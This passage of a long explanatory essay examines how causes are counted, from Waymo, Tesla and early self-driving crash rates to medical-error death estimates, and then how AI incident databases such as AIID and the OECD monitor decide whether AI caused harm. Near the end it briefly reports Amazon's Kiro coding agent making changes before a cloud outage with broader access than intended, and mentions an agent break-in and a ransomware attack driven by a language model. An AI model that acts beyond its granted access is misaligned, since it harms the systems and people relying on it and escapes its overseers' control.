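The underlying crash rates are less alike. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had roughly 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026, or about 0.7 and 3.8 per million miles. IIHS's rates were 0.28 and 1.49. Both of Waymo's rates are about two and a half times IIHS's, so the ratio between the two rates is nearly the same in both sets of figures.

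One likely reason is that the two groups treated minor crashes differently. In earlier papers, Waymo's researchers added an estimate of the crashes that human drivers never reported, whereas IIHS removed the robotaxi crashes that a person wouldn't have reported. The studies also cover different locations and years. It is reassuring that two such different methods give nearly the same reduction, although both rely on mileage figures from Waymo.

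Neither result tests the 94 percent or the one third. Both numbers came from a national sample of crashes serious enough to bring an ambulance and a tow truck, and people applied them to a future without human drivers. Waymo's cars drive in a few cities among human drivers, whose mistakes they can't eliminate. In 54 of the 64 crashes that IIHS counted, the coders did not consider the Waymo car the main contributor. The 68 percent reduction is therefore not a midpoint between a pessimistic forecast and an optimistic one.

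### What critics still dispute

Deaths are the hardest outcome to judge. By January 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes, though the company wasn't directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out to Zipper that this is a higher rate than the US average of about one death per 80 million miles.

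Two crashes are too few to support a conclusion either way. If Waymo were as safe as the average driver, and each fatal crash killed one person, it would have two or more fatal crashes over that distance nearly half the time. If it were twice as safe, that would still happen about a fifth of the time. Raifman, Koopman and Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, all agree that Waymo hasn't driven far enough. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take around 2 billion miles.

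He also objects that the cars are often empty. About half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, so a robotaxi carries an average of half a person if it has one rider the rest of the time. A taxi making the same trips would average one and a half people, including the driver. Koopman would therefore expect the robotaxi to injure a third as many occupants as the taxi even if it drove no better.

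This is a good reason to be careful with the injury figures, and Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the bias. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes they counted were empty. But empty seats can't explain why the cars also had fewer crashes that caused only property damage, or why Waymo reports 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

Empty trips also matter because a crash rate per mile doesn't account for the extra miles driven without passengers. If half of a robotaxi's driving is empty, it covers two miles for every mile with a passenger. At IIHS's rate, it would have about 2.6 crashes per million passenger-carrying miles, only 37 percent below the human rate of 4.06. This calculation is unfair to robotaxis if the alternative is an ordinary taxi, which also drives around empty, but it is reasonable if the alternative is a private car. If people also travel more because robotaxis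 are cheap and pleasant, the total number of crashes will fall by even less.

Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's center for transportation technology, told Zipper that it isn't fair to compare Waymo's mostly slow urban streets with the roads people usually drive on. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts also see the company's use of roads it has mapped in advance as a limitation. IIHS removed freeways from the human figures but couldn't match the remaining streets by speed. Nearly half of Waymo's counted crashes happened where the limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes, which may be because Waymo's cars spent more time on slower streets. Crashes on slow streets tend to be less severe but not necessarily less frequent, so it's unclear how much the difference in streets helps Waymo in the overall comparison.

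Another critic, Missy Cummings of George Mason University, argues that a company can't call its car safe without explaining how much its remote staff help. Waymo replied that an outside auditor had found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. The measured rate still fairly describes the whole service, including its staff, but it might not hold if the company had the same staff support many more cars.

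Koopman adds that a software update could make the cars more dangerous overnight, and suggests that companies "reset the odometer" after major changes. Earlier studies found crash rates 64 percent lower for Google's test cars and 55 percent lower for Waymo's driverless ones. Those results and IIHS's 68 percent suggest that the advantage has lasted through many versions of the software, but they can't rule out a bad update in the future.

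Even a sound comparison with human drivers doesn't settle how safe automated cars need to be. The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it doesn't make a vehicle "safe". They see value in comparing the cars both with how people do drive and with how well a person could drive.

### A crash rate from 2015

Peter Hancock wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Are autonomous cars really safer than human drivers?* (2018) that most comparisons between automated and human driving were "at best uneven, and at worst, unfair". One of the oldest comparisons, still circulating in July 2026, gives self-driving cars 9.1 crashes per million miles and ordinary cars 4.1, which makes the automated cars look more than twice as dangerous.

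*A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles* (Schoettle and Sivak, October 2015) covered test cars from Google, Delphi and Audi that had driven about 1.2 million miles in automated mode. Google's cars drove almost all of those miles and were involved in all 11 crashes. The self-driving cars weren't at fault in any of them. Eight of the crashes happened while the self-driving car was stopped or moving at 5 miles per hour or less, and eight were rear-end collisions.

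Because there were only 11 self-driving crashes, the margin of error on the rate of 9.1 ran from 4.5 to 16.3, while the margin on the human rate ran from 3.5 to 4.7. The researchers noted that these ranges overlapped, so they couldn't rule out that the self-driving cars were safer. They had also raised the human rate from 1.9 to 4.1 to allow for unreported crashes. That correction was sensible, but it works only if the crashes people don't report resemble the minor bumps that California made the companies report.

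Three months later, Virginia Tech researchers found the opposite. After adjusting for unreported crashes and for severity, they estimated 3.2 crashes per million miles for self-driving cars and 4.2 for ordinary ones, according to Insurance Journal's *Crash Rates Lower for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Their result calls for some caution because Google commissioned the study, and there were still too few crashes for firm conclusions. The 2015 figures describe an early test fleet with people ready to take over, and anyone who quotes them in 2026 leaves out the margin of error and more than a decade of later evidence.

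### The dispute over Tesla

People have used Tesla's safety record to argue both that its automated driving is safer than human driving and that it is more dangerous. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla reports that the average driver has one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis appeared to crash four times as often.

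Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for a gap that large, since the average driver would have had only three or four collisions over the same distance. It is more plausible that the two figures count different things as crashes. If only a quarter of the 14 were comparable to the collisions in Tesla's human figure, the gap would disappear. IIHS kept 22 percent of the incidents it examined, but it used reports from before NHTSA raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, so that share may not apply to Tesla's newer reports.

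In June 2026, the dispute was about a different product. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes in customers' cars, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, had shown a chart claiming "85% less crashes", and its finance chief had reportedly called a car using the system ten times safer than one driven by a person. After a Reuters investigation of these claims, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine them. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), lists four problems:

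- Tesla counted crashes in its own cars in which an airbag deployed, but compared them with national data on crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which include many milder ones.
- It compared its fairly new cars with all US vehicles, which are older on average and have fewer safety features.
- It counted a crash against the system only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
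- It relied on data sent automatically by the cars, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends it.

The first problem alone could make Tesla look much safer. Suppose two identical fleets each have 100 crashes that require a tow, and airbags deploy in 50 of each fleet's crashes. Counting only airbag crashes for one fleet and all towed crashes for the other would make the first appear to have half as many crashes. The other three problems would also tend to make Tesla look safer, though the senators didn't estimate by how much. Their letter is a political document, and they go beyond the evidence when they say that the choice of crash data may have been deliberate.

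Correcting all four problems would still not show how safely the software drives alone, because a person supervises it and can step in before a crash. Musk's 85 percent therefore measures something different from Waymo's 82 percent, which is for cars with nobody at the wheel.

Outsiders can't easily make this comparison properly. According to the senators, Tesla is the only company that routinely blacks out the details of its crash reports, so outsiders can't sort them by severity as IIHS did with Waymo's. NHTSA, which describes its reporting system as an early warning of defects, doesn't require companies to disclose how many miles their vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but the public can't calculate crash rates for companies that don't.

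## Do figures like this change opinions and policy?

Figures like the 94 percent can change opinions about who is to blame. In several experiments, people who read different accounts of the same accident blamed different parties, and sometimes preferred different remedies. It is much less clear whether such figures have changed laws or budgets. Officials often quote them when proposing a policy, but might have proposed it anyway.

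### Experiments on accident reports

In *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?* (2019), Goddard, Ralph and colleagues randomly assigned 999 people to read one of three versions of a news story about a driver who hit a pedestrian. The participants then divided the blame, chose a punishment for the driver and rated ways to make roads safer.

According to Gizmodo, the first of the three versions resembled ordinary news coverage and described an "accident" in which a car struck a pedestrian wearing dark clothing. The second called the event a "crash" and focused on the driver. The third was similar to the second but added a paragraph about rising pedestrian deaths on a road with fast traffic and few streetlights.

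People who read the first version were the most likely to blame the pedestrian. Pedal Love's tip sheet for journalists, *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), reports that blame on the victim drops 30 percent when the story focuses on the driver.

But blaming the driver more did not increase support for changes to infrastructure, which was 85.3 percent among people who read the pedestrian version and 85.2 percent among those who read the driver version. It rose to 93.4 percent only among people who read the third version, about the road itself. With about 333 readers per version, that 8-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 5 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. The researchers' excerpt in Streetsblog USA's *Hey, Reporters, Stop Blaming Crashes on the Victims* (2019) adds that the third version increased support for enforcement and lower speeds, and reduced support for an educational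 campaign.

The third version also gave readers new facts. Someone who learns that a road has few streetlights has a good reason to want more of them, so the result doesn't show that wording alone changes which remedies people prefer. The second version replaced "accident" with "crash", made the driver the focus of sentences and avoided blaming objects (Hannigan 2021, *News coverage affects perceived blame in traffic crashes*), so we can't tell which change mattered most. Survey respondents could also support a safer street without paying for it. Support might be much lower in a county that had to choose between a new crossing and a lower tax bill.

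The researchers wrote that news coverage influences how readers want policymakers to respond, "in turn influencing which policies are implemented". Their experiment tested the effect on readers but not the effect on policy, and it didn't test a percentage like 94 percent.

Other experiments support the finding about blame. Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability*, found in three studies that small differences in how an accident is described affect how much people blame those involved and how much they think those people should pay. In *Assigning Punishment*, a 2022 experiment on news about drivers who had killed someone, readers chose harsher punishments if the driver had been drinking. When the story mentioned the driver's immigration status, the punishment they chose depended on their politics.

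Aerossurance's *Psychology of Blame* describes a 2004 study in which Charles Naquin and Terri Kurtzberg showed people a fake newspaper article about a train collision that injured many passengers. Some read that a technical failure had caused the collision, and others that driver error had. The researchers did the same with a real internet outage at their university. In both cases, people held the organization more responsible if they thought the cause was human error. The researchers suggested that this was because human error makes people think about how someone could have avoided it.

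This seems to contradict Jennifer Homendy's complaint that the 94 percent relieved everyone else of responsibility. But a train driver works for the train company, so the driver's mistake is also the company's. Most motorists don't work for the highway department, so readers who blame a motorist have no similar reason to blame the road's designer. The experiment also compared human error with a technical fault, not with a badly designed junction.

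### Heinrich's 88 percent

In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, an American industrial safety engineer, claimed that workers' unsafe acts caused 88 percent of industrial accidents. He relied on records from supervisors and insurers. A supervisor reporting an accident has a reason to mention the worker's slip and leave out the missing machine guard, since the supervisor may have been responsible for the guard. Such records could therefore exaggerate the share of accidents caused by workers even if everything in them is true.

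Heinrich also argued that minor and serious accidents have the same causes. Safety staff call this idea Heinrich's triangle, with many minor accidents at the bottom and a few serious ones at the top. If both his claims were right, a factory could prevent deaths by watching for small lapses and correcting the workers who made them.

Many employers adopted programs of this kind. In *The Heterogeneity Principle*, Knipling and af Wåhlberg name the triangle as one basis for these programs and for devices that monitor truck drivers on the road. They also describe the evidence against it. Fred Manuele, a critic of Heinrich, found industrial cases in which behavior programs reduced minor injuries far more than major ones. By one estimate, 3 percent of drivers in crashes without injuries were drowsy, compared with 15 percent in fatal crashes. Even the 1980 edition of Heinrich's textbook allowed that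 severe accidents might arise from different circumstances than minor ones.

Heinrich's triangle has influenced research. In 2010, researchers who wanted to use near-crashes as a substitute for crashes named it as the source of their "underlying assumption".

The influence of the 88 percent figure on factories is harder to establish. The programs that followed are consistent with that figure, but also with Heinrich's triangle. Employers may also have preferred correcting workers to replacing machines, which would have made such programs attractive whatever Heinrich's figures had been.

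### Eighty percent at sea

In shipping, the usual figure is 80 percent. Soma, in *New approach to maritime safety needed*, calls it "well documented" that human error causes about that share of accidents. Others put the share anywhere from 75 to 96 percent, and the more careful of them say only that human error played some part.

In 2021, Krzysztof Wróbel traced the citations behind the 80 percent figure and called it a "myth" in his paper's title. Verbeek (2020) also challenged the claim in *That Unrelenting 80 %*, presented at a conference for naval architects.

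Part of the difficulty is deciding whose errors count. Researchers at the University of the Basque Country reviewed marine accident reports the NTSB published between 1975 and 2017 to separate the crew's errors from other people's. A misunderstanding with staff on shore is also a human error, but more training for sailors might not prevent another one.

Holloway and Johnson looked at major NTSB investigations across several kinds of transport, including shipping, and found that the reports cited organizational factors more often than "simple" human errors. This is consistent with the review that Green cited, in which the agency had attributed 26 of 27 accidents to a human, because a single report can list both a captain's mistake and several failures by the company.

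Soma, chief scientific officer at the safety firm SAYFR, uses the 80 percent figure to argue that the industry concentrates too much on technical causes, procedures and checklists. He says poor leadership or safety culture was the root cause of several recent disasters. He doesn't use the figure to blame sailors, but someone else could quote it to argue for stricter discipline on board or for crewless ships.

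### The "third leading cause of death"

The US ranks its causes of death using death certificates, which require a medical code for each cause. In *Medical error*, Makary and Daniel (2016) objected that no code exists for a breakdown in communication or a doctor's poor judgment. They instead used published studies to estimate that medical error kills 251,454 people a year in US hospitals, which would make it the third leading cause of death, after heart disease and cancer.

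*Estimating deaths due to medical error* (Shojania and Dixon-Woods, 2016) points out that this number is the simple average of four earlier estimates. According to Rheumatology Republic's *No, medical errors aren’t 3rd top cause of US deaths*, the average rate was 71 deaths per 10,000 hospital stays, which comes to roughly 250,000 deaths across the about 35 million US stays in 2013.

Three of the four estimates were based on very few deaths. The last column below shows how many deaths nationwide each sampled death would represent if someone applied that study alone to 35 million stays.

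| Study | Hospital stays reviewed | Deaths linked to harm from care | National deaths per death in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal inspectors, Medicare patients, 2008 | 838 | 12 | 42,000 |
| Ten North Carolina hospitals, 2002–2007 | 2,341 | 14 | 15,000 |
| Three hospitals, 2004 | 795 | 9 | 44,000 |

In the US crash survey, by comparison, each crash stood for about 400. Rheumatology Republic found only eight relevant deaths in the three-hospital study, rather than nine, which would lower the study's national total by 44,000. Chance could change the total by even more. With nine deaths in 795 stays, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to almost twice the observed rate, or about 180,000 to 750,000 deaths a year nationwide.

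The most serious problem is that these studies set out to count harm from medical care and had no clear method for deciding whether the harm had killed anyone. A larger sample wouldn't fix this. Shojania and Dixon-Woods give the example of a patient in intensive care with failing organs who gets a rash from an antibiotic given despite a known allergy. Doctors change the drug, and a week later the patient dies of organ failure. The patient would probably have died without the error, so in the terms used for crashes, the error was present but was not a but-for cause.

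The fourth estimate came from HealthGrades, a company that sells hospital ratings. It combined the number of complications patients developed in hospital with estimates of how many deaths such complications cause, and arrived at 389,576 preventable deaths a year, more than half of all deaths in US hospitals. The calculation is unreliable because the patients who develop complications are often the sickest to begin with. In one analysis, patients who caught a common hospital infection had an 8.0 percent risk of dying even before the infection, compared with 1.8 percent for other patients.

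Applying these rates to every hospital stay made the total even less reliable. Two of the four sources covered only Medicare patients, who are mostly 65 or older, but the most common reason for a hospital stay in the US is childbirth, which accounts for around 10 percent of stays.

Researchers who ask doctors to judge whether particular deaths were avoidable get much lower numbers. In a large British study, reviewers found that 3.6 percent of hospital deaths had at least an even chance of being avoidable. The same rate would mean roughly 25,000 of the about 700,000 hospital deaths a year in the US, a tenth of Makary and Daniel's estimate.

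The lower figure isn't settled either. It assumes that American hospitals resemble British ones. It also leaves out any death that had, say, a one in five chance of being avoidable, although better care could have prevented about 200 of every thousand such deaths. Hauer made the same objection to crash studies that look for the effect of narrow lanes one crash at a time. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017) reports that published estimates run from 6 to 27 percent of hospital deaths, which would be 42,000 to 189,000 a year in the US. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality noted that even experienced reviewers agree only moderately on whether an error contributed to a death. The true number could be well above 25,000, but 250,000 is very probably too high.

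Some people respond that the estimate leaves out categories such as missed diagnoses and unnecessary treatment. Shojania himself has estimated that about 5 percent of US hospital deaths involve a missed diagnosis that might have changed the outcome. But a patient "can only die once", as he and Dixon-Woods put it. If a patient dies after a missed diagnosis, a drug error and an infection, adding up the deaths attributed to each type of error would count that death three times.

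### Is a wrong number worth the attention?

Makary and Daniel hoped that recognizing the role of error would "heighten awareness" and guide investment in research and prevention, according to UCSF. The federal agency doubted their total but credited them with drawing attention to how poorly hospitals measure such deaths. People had defended an earlier estimate in a similar way. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, estimated that medical errors in hospitals killed 44,000 to 98,000 people a year. Critics disputed that estimate too, but Shojania and Dixon-Woods agree that it helped make patient safety a public concern.

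They still reject the defense. Their best argument is that such figures can't be used to measure progress. If the accepted number of deaths was at most 98,000 in 1999 and over 250,000 in 2016, care could have become far more dangerous, or the method could have changed. Nobody could tell from those two numbers whether 16 years of safety work had saved anyone. They also worry that counting deaths draws attention away from errors that injure people without killing them, and that doctors will stop listening to a field that blames them for a third of hospital deaths. They don't measure either risk, though both are plausible.

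Attention can also spread a claim in a distorted form. *Preventable medication harm across health care settings*, a 2020 review, describes "medication errors" as the third most common cause of death in the US. Makary and Daniel had counted medical errors of every kind, not only drug errors.

### From a number to a law

The 1999 estimate is the most promising candidate for a statistic that changed policy. *Global Trends and Forecast of the Burden of Adverse Effects* credits the report with prompting congressional hearings and systems for reporting errors. The timing fits, since a Senate committee held four hearings on patient safety in the Congress that ended in January 2001 and one more in the next Congress.

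In July 2004, Bill Frist, the Senate majority leader and a surgeon, brought a patient safety bill to the floor. The bill's findings, as printed in the Congressional Record (2004), begin with "as many as 98,000 people dying" each year and do not include the lower end of the range, 44,000. Congress passed a patient safety law in 2005.

This shows that legislators knew the number and thought it worth putting first. But the bill's findings also cite expert testimony and the institute's request for legal protections, and a smaller death toll might have led to the same law. The number also didn't determine what the law required. The 1999 report recommended mandatory nationwide reporting of serious harm, according to KFF Health News' *Will a ‘National Patient Safety Board,’ Modeled After the NTSB, Actually Fly?*, but the 2005 law let hospitals submit data voluntarily and in confidence. In 2018,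 about 40 percent of the hospitals that Medicare pays were not taking part.

A statistic changed a law only if the law would have been different without it, which is the but-for test again. A quotation in a speech isn't enough to show that. Drafts, memos or interviews could help if they showed that particular legislators changed their minds after learning the figure, rather than after a meeting with a lobbyist or a death in their district. An experiment would be better. Researchers could send the same briefing to every member of several state legislatures, include the statistic in a randomly chosen half of the copies, and compare how the two groups voted.

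Another test is whether policies that depended on a figure change after it is withdrawn. The federal government published a Safe System strategy soon after NHTSA took down the 94 percent figure, but it had already said it supported that approach, so the change in policy seems to have begun before the withdrawal. Danielson came closest to tying the figure to a budget when he used it to explain NHTSA's spending on behavior grants. Checking his explanation would require comparing the grants' share of the budget before and after the survey.

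Officials may also choose a statistic because it suits a policy they already favor. People cited the 94 percent figure to support driverless cars, campaigns to change drivers' behavior and a bill on vehicle inspections in Maine. These proposals are so different that the figure probably wasn't what led people to all of them. Citing it may still have persuaded people who were undecided, or given cautious officials a respectable reason to agree.

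The larger estimate of medical deaths has so far led to less law than the smaller one. In 2022 Representative Nanette Barragán introduced a bill to create a federal patient safety board, modeled on the NTSB. Her office's press release, *Barragán Introduces the National Patient Safety Board Act* (2022), quotes her as saying that medical errors cause "up to 10 percent of all deaths" in the country. The Jewish Healthcare Foundation, which leads the campaign for the board and had assets of nearly $186 million in 2021, called 250,000 deaths a year a conservative estimate in *House Bill Establishes Federal Agency Dedicated to Patient Safety*. The bill failed, as did a later version, which the legislation database AGORA lists as defunct in its entry *National Patient Safety Board Act of 2024* (2024).

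One failed bill doesn't show that the number had no effect, since a new federal agency is a bigger request than a voluntary reporting scheme. But there was strong competition for legislators' attention. Hospitals, nursing homes and medical professionals spent $220 million lobbying Congress in a single year, according to KFF Health News. Karen Wolk Feinstein, who runs the foundation, said the "first question" legislators always ask is where their local health systems stand on the proposal.

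## How is it decided whether AI caused an incident?

Usually an editor or a computer program decides, based on news reports. The best-known counts come from incident databases, which are collections of reported harms and near-harms involving AI. Nobody visits the scene the way NHTSA's researchers did for the crash survey. The databases also have different rules, so an event can count as an AI incident in one and be left out of another.

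### Who decides

Human editors decide what counts as an incident in the AI Incident Database (AIID), launched in 2020. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to apply the but-for test, which asks whether the incident would have happened without the AI system. There must also be a specific event and either real harm or a near miss. Editors normally leave out forecasts, general criticism of a product, errors that nobody relied on and routine downtime.

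The Indiana crash team used a similar test in the 1970s, but also inspected the cars and interviewed the drivers. AIID's editors work from published sources, and according to the guide, the database "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". Many of its titles therefore contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". Editors also record who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. Atherton and McGregor warn that calling a system "implicated" doesn't mean it was solely responsible or that its developer broke the law.

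The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses software to decide. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models from OpenAI then label each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. An incident is an event in which AI "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, and a hazard is one in which it plausibly could. The models also label each article separately. If the labels differ, the event is given the most common one, so it can change from an incident to a hazard because of how most reporters described it.

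The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* includes hazards that are very far from harm. In mid-September 2026, eight of the 16 entries at the top of its front page were hazards. One was a speech in which an Australian bank's chief executive warned about AI. Another was a disagreement over whether AI might one day crash the price of Bitcoin. The monitor's running total includes entries like these, so it is not a count of harms.

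### One event or several?

AIID's editors record incidents separately from the news reports about them. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the database then held over 750 incidents, with more than 3,000 supporting reports. Counting reports instead of incidents would have given a total about four times as high. If a lawsuit follows an incident, editors attach it to the existing entry.

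Editors have more discretion over repeated harms. A coordinated scam campaign can be one incident, but an editor may add a separate entry for one of its victims if that case is useful to look up on its own. Each entry adds one to the total, even though entries differ widely in size. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists one entry for Discord's automated moderation, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and another for scammers who used AI-generated images of a missing dog to ask one Florida family for a fake vet payment.

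The OECD's software compares each new event with the ten most similar existing ones and uses a language model to determine whether they belong together. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry. The September front page seems to contain some reports that were wrongly separated and others that were wrongly combined. Two entries dated a day apart describe hostile groups, including people in Yemen working on weapons, misusing Anthropic's AI models. Both probably come from the same company report. A third entry combines a break-in by OpenAI's software agents with an unrelated copyright lawsuit.

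### Why the counts are rising

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monthly count of incidents, which excludes hazards, peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326. At that average, the OECD would record about 3,900 incidents a year, nearly 11 times AIID's total for 2025. By early December 2026, the OECD monitor listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards in all.

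Even the total for a past year can change. TechRound reported that the news site Cybernews had found 346 AIID cases for 2025, not 362. Stanford HAI notes that editors keep updating earlier years, which may explain the difference.

The rise could reflect more harm or more use of AI. If use also grew by 55 percent, incidents per use would not have changed. Neither database records how much AI is used, so neither can show whether using it is becoming more dangerous.

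Press attention also affects how many incidents are recorded, because both databases depend on journalists. According to the OECD monitor, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share adjusts for how much reporters write about AI, but not for how much people use AI. More articles about AI companies' profits, for example, would lower the share even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

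The editors' interests also affect the AIID count. They added 108 entries in the three months to January 2026 and 148 in the three months to July. Atherton explains that the later batch partly reflects what he chose to research. After reading about manipulated videos in Kosovo's election, he worked backward through the local press, and at least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. Fewer than half of the 148 describe events dated within those three months, and one is about a wrongful arrest in 2021.

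Stanford HAI also reports a survey of business leaders, conducted with McKinsey, that doesn't depend on the press. The share of organizations reporting an AI incident was 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025. But among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent. The affected companies may have suffered more harm or become better at noticing it. The survey leaves out scams against private individuals, which make up a large part of AIID. Harm from AI probably increased, since more people are using it for more things, but these counts can't show by how much.

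### Seven outages in November 2026

A week of technology failures in November 2026 shows how much the counting rule matters. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes seven outages and the explanations companies and officials gave.

| Date | Organization | Explanation given | Reported link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
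| Nov. 11 | Microsoft | Hidden defect in a network fix | Company ruled out AI |
| Nov. 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | Network malfunction | None |
| Nov. 16 | United Airlines | System outage | None |
| Nov. 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug | None |
| Nov. 17 | Apple | Internal update | None |
| Nov. 17 | Marriott | Technical issue | None |
| Nov. 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance | Patching of flaws that AI helped find |

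If we count only outages where AI was the immediate cause, the total is zero. No company or official blamed an AI system for any of the outages.

If an incident counts as caused by AI whenever it would not have happened without AI, the count is probably one. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used to run websites, and organizations rushed to fix them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" as expected after this patching, and that this happened at the NSA. Without the AI discovery, the agency would probably not have been installing those fixes that week.

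That answer is open to dispute, because someone else might have found the flaws later, and the same patch might then have failed on another day. The count could also be two, since Microsoft didn't explain what its network fix was for. If the fix addressed a flaw that AI had found, AI was a but-for cause of that outage too, even though the company was right that no AI system had malfunctioned.

If coverage of an outage only has to mention AI for the outage to count, the total is seven. All seven appear in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026), whose headline already called them "AI-driven" on November 18, the day after the last one.

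The share of outages due to AI is therefore 0, 14 or 100 percent, depending on the rule. The but-for answer, 14 percent, is the most informative, though it needs an explanation. "AI caused one outage in seven" would make most readers think that an AI system broke something at the NSA, when AI had helped find a weakness that people then fixed badly. A list of outages also leaves out any attacks that the patches prevented.

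AIID's editors would probably record none of the seven, since they exclude routine downtime and stories in which AI is only peripheral. The OECD's definition covers indirect harm and disruption of critical infrastructure, so it could include the NSA outage.

### The 80 percent ransomware figure

The closest parallel to the 94 percent figure comes from research on ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. In April 2025, researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security published a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). It attributed 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83 percent, to "AI-enabled Threat Actors".

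They named eight criminal groups that they believed used AI and counted every attack by those groups in 2024 as AI-driven, without determining whether AI had played a part in each one. By this method, if a group had used AI only once, even to write an email, all its attacks would count as AI-driven.

The total of 2,811 is also misleading. It is exactly the number of 2024 attacks by ten groups in a later table and excludes attacks by any other group, though Siegel and colleagues presented it as all recorded ransomware events. The 80.83 percent is therefore the share of those ten groups' attacks that came from eight of them. The other two, Play and Medusa, account for the remaining 539. The table's heading describes all ten as "AI Associated", so by that label the share would have been 100 percent.

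The evidence that the eight groups used AI was thin. For Akira, which carried out 314 of the attacks, the table cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", but the attacks in the table took place in 2024. FunkSec is the only group whose cited source has a title describing the group as already powered by AI. Its 74 attacks are 2.6 percent of the total, and some of them may not have used AI.

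Siegel and colleagues also described WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered attacks. Both date from 2017 and spread by exploiting a flaw in Windows.

The claim grew simpler as it spread. *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, September 2025) reported that 80.83 percent of the incidents "were powered by artificial intelligence" and added that the statistic wasn't theoretical. The paper it covered is partly responsible, because its summary states that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" and its subtitle makes the same claim. NHTSA's researchers, by contrast, had warned against this kind of misreading.

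Security specialists objected that autumn. According to Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, Kevin Beaumont, who responds to cyberattacks for a living, wrote that criminals mostly get in with stolen passwords or through devices that haven't been updated. He also wrote, "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing." TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, mocked the paper's methods. MIT took the paper down and said a revised version was coming, Techzine reported.

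Siegel responded that the paper's main points were that criminals were using AI more, that someone should find a way to measure this, and that companies could prepare. These points are reasonable, but if nobody had found a way to measure AI use in ransomware, the paper had no basis for a figure with two decimal places.

Beaumont's own claim is now out of date. In July 2026, AIID recorded a ransomware attack on a company's live database that was reportedly driven by a language model. One case shows that AI ransomware exists, but it doesn't support the 80 percent figure for 2024.

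### Blaming the nearest person

The outage coverage and the ransomware paper overstated AI's role. Companies and courts can also understate it by blaming whoever was closest to the machine. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator with little real control can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the automated system and the company behind it.

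The death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe in 2018, partly fits this description. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone.

But the board also listed several contributing factors. Uber had assessed the risks and supervised its drivers poorly, and had done too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine is driving. Arizona's oversight of such tests was inadequate, and Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk. The investigators also found that Uber's software had not been designed to account for pedestrians there.

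Prosecutors treated the same death very differently. In 2019 they found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Watching the road was Vasquez's job and she could probably have stopped the car, so she wasn't purely a crumple zone. Prosecutors also have to prove that a particular defendant committed a crime, which is much harder when the failure is spread across a company. Still, the death probably wouldn't have happened if she had been paying attention, or if the software hadn't failed. It could therefore be counted as human error or as an AI failure, depending on whether a reader knew only about the criminal case or only about the software.

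Amazon classified an outage involving its own AI tool as human error, which favored the company. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that the outage, at Amazon's cloud business the previous December, had followed changes made by Kiro, its AI coding agent. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", not AI error, because an engineer had broader access than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool.

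Amazon's explanation may be accurate without ruling out AI as a cause. The access settings were a but-for cause if narrower access would have stopped the change, and Kiro was also a but-for cause if an engineer with the same access would not have made the change. Amazon sells Kiro, so it had a commercial reason to mention only the settings.

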